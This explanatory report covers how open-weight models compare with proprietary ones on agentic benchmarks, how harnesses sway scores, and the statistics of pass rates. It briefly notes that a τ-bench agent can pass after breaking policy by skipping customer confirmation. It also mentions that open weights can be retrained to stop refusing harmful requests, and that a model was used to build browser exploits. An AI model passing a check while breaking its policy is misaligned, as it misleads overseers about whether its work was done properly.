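# How far open-weight AI models trail proprietary ones on agentic benchmarks, and how synthetic training data narrows the gap

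## Open-weight models, agents and the benchmarks that test them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and many of Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight. A proprietary, or closed, model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Opus 5.5, stays on its maker's machines, and people can use it only through the maker's service. "Open" refers only to the weights, and many companies that publish them keep the training data private.

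The largest open-weight models need one or more whole servers to run. Small models, defined here as those with roughly 4 to 35 billion parameters, run on one or a few graphics cards, and a university group can afford to retrain them.

People who forecast how fast AI capabilities spread closely watch the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. A company can limit who uses a proprietary model, monitor it for misuse and withdraw it if something goes wrong. It can't do this with an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied the weights, and anyone with a copy can train the model further, for instance to stop it refusing harmful requests. So roughly when an open-weight model catches up with today's best proprietary model, no single company will be able to control access to today's best abilities. In *Open-weight models*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates the lag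 at some months. The same page gives an example of the risk from October 2026, when Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks that a model must solve by acting over many steps, using tools in an environment that responds to its actions. A test in which the model answers one question at a time is a poor measure of work such as writing an exploit, which involves reading code, running it, seeing it fail and trying again.

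### An agent at work

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to look up a booking or run a program. This software, called a harness (or scaffold), builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and determines when to stop. Most harnesses follow some version of a pattern called ReAct. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes ReAct as a pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning in plain text and calling tools, using each result to choose its next step.

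Take an invented case. An airline's customer writes in, gives her booking reference and asks to move her Friday flight to Saturday.

1. The harness puts together a prompt from the airline's policy document, a list of tools with a description of each, and the customer's message, and sends it to the model.
2. The model writes a line of reasoning (it needs the booking first) and then a call to a tool named `get_booking`. So far this is only text. The harness recognises the call, runs it on the airline's database and adds the result to the prompt: a standard economy ticket for Friday.
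3. The model checks the booking against the policy, which allows date changes on standard economy for a fee of $60 once the customer has agreed. It writes a message that names the fee and asks whether to go ahead. The harness delivers the message and brings back her answer, which is yes.
4. The model writes a second call, `change_flight`, with the booking reference and the number of the Saturday flight. The harness runs the call, and the database changes.
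5. The model writes to the customer that she now flies on Saturday. She has no further questions, and the harness ends the conversation.

After the attempt ends, a program called the verifier checks whether it succeeded. It compares the database with the state a correct attempt would have left, with the Saturday flight on this booking, one charge of $60, and everything else unchanged. Only this final state counts, so an attempt with three needless lookups and a clumsily worded question still passes. An attempt that books the Sunday flight fails, even if its messages are polite. The full record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the environment's replies, is called a trajectory.

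Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* on this plan at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer from instructions that the agent never sees. The team wrote those instructions so that the policy and the customer's wishes together allow exactly one final database. To find ambiguities, they ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and reviewed the tasks with low success rates. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can still pass after breaking the policy by returning an item without first getting the customer's confirmation, because the final database is correct.

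A model's score also depends on the harness it runs in. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of a command-line benchmark, reports that the same OpenAI model scored up to 29.9 percentage points lower in a different harness.

### Five benchmarks and their versions

τ²-bench (read "tau-squared") extends Sierra's design to problems in which the customer has to do something too. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, have 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks, and in telecom the simulated customer holds tools as well, so that the agent must talk a person through, say, switching off airplane mode. Retail and airline tasks pass on the final database and on whatever facts the agent had to tell the customer; telecom tasks pass if certain statements about the final state are true, for instance that the phone has service. The simulated customers are fallible. Barres and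 colleagues put the simulator's error rate at 16% in telecom and at 40% in the older retail domain, with critical errors at 6% and 12%.

The current version is τ³-bench, which Sierra released on 18 March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes a voice test, repairs to faulty tasks in the three older domains, and a new banking domain in which the agent has to search 698 documents. Harbor's packaged edition, *tau3-bench*, has 375 tasks. Researchers who train agents still report τ²-bench scores, as *BehaviorPilot* (2026) did in November. Because of the repairs, scores on the two versions cannot be compared, even within the same domain.

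The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model picks the right tool, fills in its arguments correctly, and refrains from calling a tool when none fits. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) checks a single call by parsing it into a syntax tree and comparing the tree with a reference, so the model fails an item for a wrong argument but not for a stray space. In longer conversations, the calls act on simulated systems that keep their state between turns. Version 4, announced in July 2025 according to the project notes in G-REPA's *bfcl_eval*, is still the version in use. It has 5,106 items, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*.

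BFCL's overall score is a weighted average of category scores, not a pass rate over all those items. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) lists the official weights: 40% for web search and memory, 30% for multi-turn conversations, and 10% each for single calls on curated functions, single calls on user-contributed functions, and recognising when no function applies. Web search and memory have the largest weight but only 665 items, about 13% of the total. Many papers report only part of the benchmark, so a "BFCL score" is hard to use without knowing what it covers. *BehaviorPilot* uses only the multi-turn conversations, while *ImproveAnyTask* leaves out web search, rescales the rest, and warns that the result is not comparable to the official score.

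Terminal-Bench tests a model on command-line tasks such as compiling a program, training a model or repairing a broken configuration. Each task consists of a written instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment that the tester can reset for each attempt), a set of tests that determine whether the attempt passes, and a reference solution (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*). The benchmark's own harness, Terminus 2, offers no specialised tools. At each step, the model receives the terminal's current output and writes back an analysis, a plan, the keystrokes to send and a flag for whether the task is complete. The score is the share of tasks solved, generally averaged over several runs of the whole set (Epoch AI, *Terminal-Bench*).

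Terminal-Bench scores depend heavily on the version used. Version 2.0, from November 2025, has 89 tasks. Version 2.1, from May 2026, has the same tasks with 28 of them repaired. In one, according to the release notes of Terminal-Bench (2026), the instructions called for PostgreSQL while the tests expected Spark SQL, a different SQL dialect. Version 3.0 followed in July with 74 new, harder tasks. For the current version, 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents a flat limit of eight hours. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* dates this version to August and counts 66 tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5, always run in the Claude Code harness, solved 83.8% of tasks in version 2.1 and 33.8% in version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench, and 44.5% in version 4.0, according to Snorkel AI's leaderboard. The research on small models discussed later mostly uses version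 2.0.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues (fault reports and requests) from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People validated each issue, according to *SWE-TRACE* (2026). The model gets an issue and the code of a Python project, and has to find and change the relevant files. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), its change counts as a solution if it passes the new tests for the fix and the project's existing tests still pass.

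*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) uses the same design with longer tasks. It has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, including some that would take a professional hours or days. Part of the set is private so that it cannot leak into training data. OpenAI reports that the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why the company stopped using Verified and, at the time, recommended SWE-bench Pro. Some tests in Verified require details that the issue never mentions, so a model that saw the problems during training has an advantage on those tests. This complicates comparisons between open-weight and proprietary models, which may have had different exposure to the problems. Verified is still common in work on small models.

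### Counting successes over several attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The usual pass rate is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Testers often run the whole set of tasks several times to estimate this rate more precisely. *BehaviorPilot*, for instance, averages over four runs, and the result is still pass@1.

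Two other measures, pass@k and pass^k, score repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can generate several candidates and keep one that passes the tests. Pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. It suits customer service, where every caller with the same problem should get the right outcome. Suppose a model's attempts are independent and each has a 60% chance of success. Its pass@1 is then 60%, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and its pass^3 is 0.6³, or about 22%.

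To estimate the two from data, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and averages over the tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right] \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For a given task, pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, out of the n recorded, in which every attempt succeeded. If three of four attempts succeed and k = 2, there are six possible pairs. Three contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. All six contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

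The 94% and 22% above hold only if every task is equally hard for the model, which isn't true of real benchmarks. At the other extreme, a model that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 60%. Actual results fall in between. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the retail tasks in 2024, its pass^1 was about 61% and its pass^8 about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of being solved, pass^8 would have been 2%. So GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and many others only occasionally.

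### How a small model learns from recorded attempts

In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains further on recorded trajectories and learns to reproduce the actions in them. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) split each trajectory at the model's turns and trained only on the text the model should write, with the customer's messages and the tools' replies as context.

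In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the behaviour in well-rewarded attempts more likely. Li and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure. OpenAI's model o4-mini simulated the tools' replies, with no real environment behind them, and also judged whether the task was done.

Distillation is training a model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. The term refers to where the data come from, so it overlaps with supervised fine-tuning, and training a small model on a stronger model's trajectories is both. A synthetic trajectory is one that a model produced on a practice task, usually a machine-made one, for use as training data.

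Pi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on synthetic trajectories. This raised the share of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks it solved from 3.4%, as originally released, to 27.4%. That is about level with the 23.9% solved by Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model fifteen times its size.

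## Running the models under the same harness

A published pass rate depends on the harness as well as the model. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares nine Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries that all used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved 58.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 79.8% in ForgeCode, which another company makes. Its scores in the other seven harnesses fell in between. An open-weight model that scored 70% on the same tasks would trail Opus 4.6 by about ten points if compared with the ForgeCode result, but lead it by twelve if compared with the Claude Code result.

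### How a harness can rescue a failing attempt

Harness developers make at least six choices that can decide whether an attempt passes: what prompt to use, which tools to provide, how to parse the model's text, how to handle errors, how to shorten long histories, and when to stop.

The prompt tells the model how to work. A model may write a fix, see that the program starts, and stop there. A line in the prompt telling it to run the tests first can help it discover that some fail. Engineers at LangChain, which makes software for agents, kept the model fixed and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing the prompt, the software between the model and its tools, and the checks on finished work. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite this example in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. The engineers changed all three together, so the result doesn't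 show how much the prompt contributed.

The same tools can suit one model and cause errors in another. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, in a harness called Goose, which offers a command line and a tool for reading images but no tool for reading text files. In 261 runs they inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, and 68 of those were to `read` or `read_file`. It made no such calls in OpenCode, a harness that has a tool for reading text files. Other models in Goose read the files from the command line.

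Parsing is how the harness determines whether the model's text contains a tool call. Suppose the airline agent described earlier writes a correct `change_flight` call but leaves off the closing bracket. One harness treats the text as a message and sends it to the customer, and the flight never changes. Another returns an error, the model writes the call again, and the attempt passes. Retries also help when the fault lies outside the model. If the airline's database times out, a harness that repeats the call a second later hides the problem. One that passes on an empty result may lead the model to tell the customer that she has no booking.

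A model can only take in a limited amount of text, so on long tasks the harness has to drop or summarise some of the history, and it can drop text the model still needs. Yao, Tan and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a harness called Nanobot. In 38 of them, the harness had replaced a tool's result, before the model had seen it, with a notice that it had been shortened. In one of these runs, the model kept rereading small pieces of source code and didn't write the first line of its solution until its 46th request.

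Finally, the harness has to limit how long a model can work on a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also in Nanobot, made more than 40 requests on 85 of 274 tasks and earned full credit on 19 of those 85. A limit of 40 requests would have cut off all 19 successful attempts, though the model would not have reached that limit in any other harness in the study.

### One model in several harnesses

The table compares results for the same model under different harnesses. Zhang and colleagues collected all the figures except those for Opus 4.6.

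| Model | Benchmark | Change of harness | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 | automatic tuning of the harness | 69.7% to 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | SEAL to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent to xAI's own | 58.6% to 72–75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench | Claude Code to ForgeCode | 58.0% to 79.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | SWE-Agent to HAL Generalist | 68% to 34% |
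| GPT-5 (medium effort) | SWE-bench Verified Mini | SWE-Agent to HAL Generalist | 46% to 12% |

Under SEAL, the standard harness for SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Moving Opus 4.5 to Claude Code changed its score by about twice that 4.9-point range.

The largest changes in the table come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs agents on nine benchmarks. SWE-Agent is a harness for repairing code and HAL Generalist is meant for tasks of any kind, so some of the drop comes from using a general tool for a specialized job. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, but a drop of 34 points is far too large to be luck. Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 22 points in both harnesses, so changing the harness can halve a score without changing the gap between two models. But OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points in the same switch, and so lost ground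 to both.

### How much is the model and how much the harness?

Zhang and colleagues claim that on long tasks, among leading models of comparable ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They argue from theory that a model's only information at each step is the text the harness gives it, so its recovery from an error depends on what the harness feeds back. This explains why harnesses could matter a lot, but measuring how much they do matter requires running every model in every harness.

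The score of model *m* in harness *h* then splits into four parts:

$$B(m,h) = \mu + a_m + b_h + c_{mh}$$

Here μ is the average of the whole grid, $a_m$ is the model's average minus μ, and $b_h$ is the harness's average minus μ. The remainder, $c_{mh}$, combines how well the model suits the harness (the interaction) with random variation. The variances of $a_m$, $b_h$ and $c_{mh}$ add up to the total variance of the scores, so each accounts for a percentage of it.

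Zhang and colleagues ran one proprietary model, GPT-5.4, and two open-weight models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Of the three harnesses, the minimal one had no retries, no checks and no shortening of the history. The improved one added retries, a shorter context and simpler tool descriptions. The full one also checked each step, looked for loops and could return to an earlier saved state.

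| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

GLM-5.1 averages 58.2 across harnesses, the full harness averages 63.2 across models, and the whole grid averages 58.1. With no interaction between model and harness, GLM-5.1 should therefore score 63.2 in the full harness. It scores 65.5, and the extra 2.3 points come from interaction and luck. Over the whole grid, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance in scores, the model for 3%, and interaction and luck for the other 9%.

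These shares depend heavily on which models and harnesses the team tested. The team chose three models that sat close together on a coding leaderboard, which keeps the model's share small, and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, which makes the harness's share large. The team also counts six reversals, out of nine possible, in which two models swap places between harnesses. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt in 200, so I would not put much weight on those three when ranking the models.

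*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, with 84,600 attempts by 19 models across five harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi). The models attempted 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models tested, graded 90 of the tasks and agreed with human graders on 89.9% of the sampled decisions. Among the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst model in a harness was 47.9 points. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.3 points.

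Among the five highest-scoring models the order flips, with 7.9 points across models and 9.6 across harnesses. Koc and colleagues warn against making a general rule of this, because they selected the five by their scores. Any five neighbours at the top of a list will have similar scores, and nothing in that selection narrows the differences between harnesses. The same split of variance, applied to the scores they publish, shows how far the answer depends on the choice of models:

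| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction and luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| ShellBench, 18 models | 94% | under 1% | 5% |
| ShellBench, top 5 models | 19% | 40% | 41% |

So the claim holds up for models that are already close, but not for the field as a whole. The proprietary GPT-6 Astra leads the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on ShellBench by 32.0 points in Claude Code and by 46.5 in Hermes. No choice among these harnesses would put DeepSeek ahead, but the choice changes the gap by 14.5 points. If the gap were only five points, the choice of harness could easily decide which model leads.

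### Whether a ranking survives a change of harness

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well two harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models. They used 29,923 attempts from HAL's nine benchmarks, and their measure runs from 0 (one harness's ranking tells you nothing about another's) to 1 (the two agree completely):

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n + \sigma_{MA}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

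$\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across harnesses, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from some models working better with particular harnesses. The other two terms are the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks ($\sigma_{IM}^2$) and the remaining variance ($\sigma_e^2$). The contributions of both shrink as the number of tasks, *n*, grows.

Agreement was 0.852 (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 (0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, but the intervals do not overlap, so agreement very probably differs between the two benchmarks.

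Adding tasks to a benchmark won't fix low agreement between harnesses. If the variance from fit is as large as the variance between models, agreement between two harnesses cannot exceed 0.5, even with infinitely many tasks, because $\sigma_{MA}^2$ remains in the formula after the terms divided by *n* vanish. In that case, averaging each model over four harnesses could raise the reliability of the model ranking to 0.8. Using the actual data, Hardy and colleagues calculate that unlimited extra tasks would raise that reliability by at most 0.10 on any benchmark, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness were much more reliable, at 0.935 or above on every benchmark.

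Their analysis also bears on the claim that harnesses matter more than models. Pooling all nine benchmarks, they found about even odds that models contribute more variance to the scores than harnesses do. The harness does seem to affect which tasks a model solves, even where the total barely changes.

### Are open-weight models more sensitive to the harness?

Zhang and colleagues report that Epoch AI found that changing only the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. If open-weight models were generally more sensitive to the harness, a poorly chosen one would exaggerate their lag. This comparison doesn't establish that they are, because the two models differ in much besides the availability of their weights. In Zhang and colleagues' own grid, GLM-5.1's score changed by 13.0 points, and those of Kimi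 K2.6 and GPT-5.4 by 8.5 each.

The larger grids suggest that open-weight models' scores vary more with the harness. On ShellBench, the median range in a model's score across harnesses is 6.2 points for the nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 11.0 points for the six from Chinese companies, which publish the weights of most of their models. On Harness-Bench, it is 5.5 points for OpenAI's three models and 7.4 for the other seven, whose developers publish weights.

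Two things could produce this pattern even if openness played no part. Weaker models may need more help from the harness. Yao, Tan and colleagues found that, among the ten models on Harness-Bench, those with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). This can't fully explain the pattern, because GPT-6 Luna had the lowest average on ShellBench but a range of only 6.2 points. Harnesses may also work better with the models they were designed for. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 10.4% in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and between 19.6% and 24.1% in the other four, but Qwen 3.8 Flash had its best score in Codex.

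The risk of testing in only one harness is clearer for small models. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 points on Harness-Bench in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, where it kept trying to call the missing file reader. (These averages include partial credit and come from one attempt per task.) It trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.9 points in OpenCode and 45.6 in Goose. Most of the gap in Goose came from a poor fit between the model and that harness, so testing only there would have been misleading. Some small models are less sensitive to the harness. Scores for Gemma-4-31B, another small open-weight model, varied by only 7.4 points.

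The choice of harness can also change which model ranks higher. GLM-5.3 earned full credit on more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode (35.8% to 27.0%) but on fewer in OpenClaw (26.6% to 31.0%).

### The launch tables of September 2026

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each released models and published a table of benchmark scores. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares these scores. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the launch scores were 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

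These scores were produced under different conditions, which the companies disclosed only in part, so they don't reliably show that Meta is ahead. DeepSWE has a public leaderboard with a common set-up. According to Epoch AI, every model runs in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent and attempts the full set of tasks four times. Datacurve, which runs the leaderboard, explains that the same tasks also run in Claude Code, Codex and other harnesses. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists Anthropic's earlier Opus 5 at 74.0%, a figure that Marie traces to the public leaderboard. That is 6.6 points above Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic describes as its most capable model. Fable 5.1 may be worse at these tasks, but a difference in set-up seems a more likely explanation.

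AutomationBench, a test of office workflows made by the software company Zapier, shows a bigger discrepancy. Anthropic lists Opus 5 at 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6%, while Meta lists them at 50.3% and 46.7%. The harness is probably not the main cause, because the test has two versions that are scored differently. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* counts a task only if every requirement is met, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Opus 5's score on Zapier's test as 26.2%, close to Anthropic's figure. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a version that scores the share of objectives a model meets without breaking a rule. Fable 5, a close relative of Opus 5, gets 48.6% on that version, close to Meta's figure for Opus 5. So Anthropic may have reported complete successes and Meta partial credit, though neither company's table confirms it. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use,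 Meta's table lists Opus 5 at 68.3% with partial credit and 31.4% without.

Meta reports a score of 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3 on AutomationBench, and Anthropic reports 26.9% for Opus 5. In Meta's own table, however, Opus 5 is slightly ahead.

Companies rarely run their rivals' models themselves for these tables. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that rivals' figures generally come from their developers or from public leaderboards. Marie noticed that OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 repeats four numbers from Anthropic's table in the same order. As Marie points out, copying a score is fine if the source is clear and the set-up is the same, and may be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. But a company may tune the harness for its new model and compare the result with an old score for a rival's model. To guard against this, a company can test the rival's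 model itself and use the higher of the new and published scores. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for an earlier model, describes such a policy but makes an exception for coding and agentic benchmarks, where Meta normally used rivals' self-reported scores.

### Two sound designs and what to disclose

Running all models in the same harness is a sound way to compare them. SWE-bench does this on its "Bash Only" leaderboard, where every model works in mini-SWE-agent with a command line and no special tools. The test is cheap to run, and anyone with an open-weight model can repeat it. This approach also suits studies of training data, as long as the model is tested in the same harness before and after training. Whether the new skill carries over to another harness needs a separate test.

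A ranking from a single harness may hold only in that harness. Developers may have trained a model with particular tools and conventions, as Gorinova and colleagues note, and a common harness can then put it at a disadvantage. On ShellBench, all five OpenAI models had their lowest score in Claude Code. The leading entries in Terminal-Bench's science benchmark instead pair each model with its maker's harness, with Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This helps a customer choose between the two products, but it can't separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's. The maker's harness also isn't always the best one, as the 58.0% for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code shows.

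The other sound design is a full grid, which runs every model in every harness, with at least two of each. Unlike a test in a single harness, a grid shows whether a model's lead holds when the harness changes. It costs more, and the result still depends on which harnesses the tester picks. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody has a good measure of how different two harnesses are. Testers could run fewer tasks and spend some of the savings on more harnesses. Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each of HAL's nine benchmarks would rank models with a reliability of roughly 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000.

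A single open harness is a reasonable default for measuring the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, with a second harness as a check when the gap is under about ten points. Whichever design a tester uses, readers need to know the following.

- The exact model, its reasoning effort, and for an open-weight model the company that served it. Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.8% on ShellBench at its lowest effort and 48.9% at its highest. Koc and colleagues left DeepSeek V4.1 Flash out of one harness because they could not fix which provider served it.
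- The harness and its version, with the prompt, the tools and their descriptions, and any permissions or network access.
- How the harness shortens the history, handles malformed calls and retries failures, and whether it checks the work before submitting it.
- The limits on steps, tokens and time, and whether a crash outside the model counts as a failure.
- The version of the benchmark and the tasks included. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7 on 489, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The effect there was probably negligible, but readers can only judge that if they know.
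- The scoring rule, in particular whether partial success earns credit, and the number of attempts per task.
- The origin of every rival's score: a new run in the same set-up, or a copy from a leaderboard or another company's announcement.

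## Deciding whether a difference in pass rates means anything

Two research groups can test the same model on the same benchmark, with nominally the same harness, and report scores five points apart. Some of that difference is chance, and the rest comes from settings that the harness's name doesn't specify, such as time limits and machine size.

### The error in a single pass rate

A benchmark's tasks are a small sample of the jobs people might give a model. A different set of tasks of the same kind would produce a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how large that difference typically is. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, with one attempt at each, it is

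$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 32-billion-parameter model that Pi and colleagues trained solved 27.4% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The standard error of that pass rate is √(0.274 × 0.726 / 89), or about 4.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 18% to 37%.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. The table shows the standard error for a model that solves half the tasks in one run, and how large the gap between two such models must be to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level when only their totals are known.

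| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 50 | 7.1 points | 20 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 | 17 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | 89 | 5.3 | 15 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 114 | 4.7 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 6 |

Most published differences between neighbouring models are smaller than the last column. Repeated runs and task-by-task comparison both bring the requirement down.

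### What repeated runs remove

Write $p_i$ for the model's chance of solving task *i*, and *k* for the number of runs that a paper averages. The squared standard error of the average is then

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nk}$$

The first term comes from the choice of tasks, and the second from random variation between runs of the same task. With one run per task, the two terms add up to *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term.

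In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, before any extra training, six times on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It averaged 46.2%, with a spread between runs of 3.9 points. The simple formula gives a standard error of 5.3 points for one run. If the spread is a standard deviation, random variation between runs contributes 3.9 points and the choice of tasks contributes 3.6 (their squares add up to the square of 5.3). Averaging six runs cuts the variation between runs to 3.9/√6, or 1.6 points. Six times the computing therefore reduces the total error from 5.3 points to 3.9, and more runs can't reduce it below the 3.6 points that come from the choice of tasks.

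The ± figures in papers and on leaderboards are often smaller than this because they cover only the luck involved in repeated attempts at the same tasks. Pi and colleagues report 27.4 ± 2.4, about half the 4.7 points worked out above. A figure that small can hardly include the variation from the choice of tasks, which differ widely in difficulty. The model failed every attempt at the 11 tasks in scientific computing and mathematics but succeeded on half its attempts at model training. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, as Gorinova and colleagues reproduce it, Opus 4.6 in the Terminus 2 harness has 62.9 ± 2.7, where the formula gives 5.1. The smaller figures are fine for a claim about these 89 tasks, but a claim about command-line work in general needs the larger ones. Even those understate the uncertainty, since the people who wrote the tasks didn't draw them at random.

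Pi and colleagues write that their model, at 27.4%, outperforms the much larger Qwen3-Coder, at 23.9 ± 2.8%. If the ± figures are standard errors, the 3.5-point gap has a standard error of 3.7 points and could easily be due to chance. If they are 95% intervals, or standard deviations over five runs (scores on single tasks move in steps of 20 points, which suggests five), the gap is still not statistically significant at the 5% level. These results show only that the two models are about level. The rise from 3.4% to 27.4% through training is far too large to be due to chance.

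### Comparing two models task by task

Two models that attempt the same tasks tend to fail on the same hard ones, so comparing them task by task can measure the gap between them more precisely than comparing their totals. Suppose model A solves 36 of 89 tasks and model B solves 45. The gap is 10.1 percentage points, but its standard error, calculated from the totals alone, is 7.4 points, so the gap could be due to luck.

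Now suppose the detailed results show 33 tasks that both models solve and 41 that defeat both. Those 74 tasks tell us nothing about which model is better. Of the other 15, B alone solves 12 and A alone solves 3. With *b* and *c* for these two counts, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

which comes to 4.2 points, so the gap is now 2.4 standard errors wide. A simpler check, the sign test, treats each of the 15 tasks as a coin toss. If the models were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3 would turn up 3.5% of the time. The same two totals, 36 and 45, thus give a much firmer answer once the tester publishes results for each task. With several runs per task, the tester subtracts the two models' success rates on each task and divides the standard deviation of these differences by √*n*.

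### The same configuration, run twice

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, and it scored 0.733. When they repeated the run with the same harness, user simulator and settings, it scored 0.867. The result was the same in both runs for 13 tasks, and the other two went from failure to success.

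Both runs used a temperature of 0, at which a model should always pick the most likely next word. An agent can still behave differently from run to run, because small numerical differences on the server can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the conversation then diverges.

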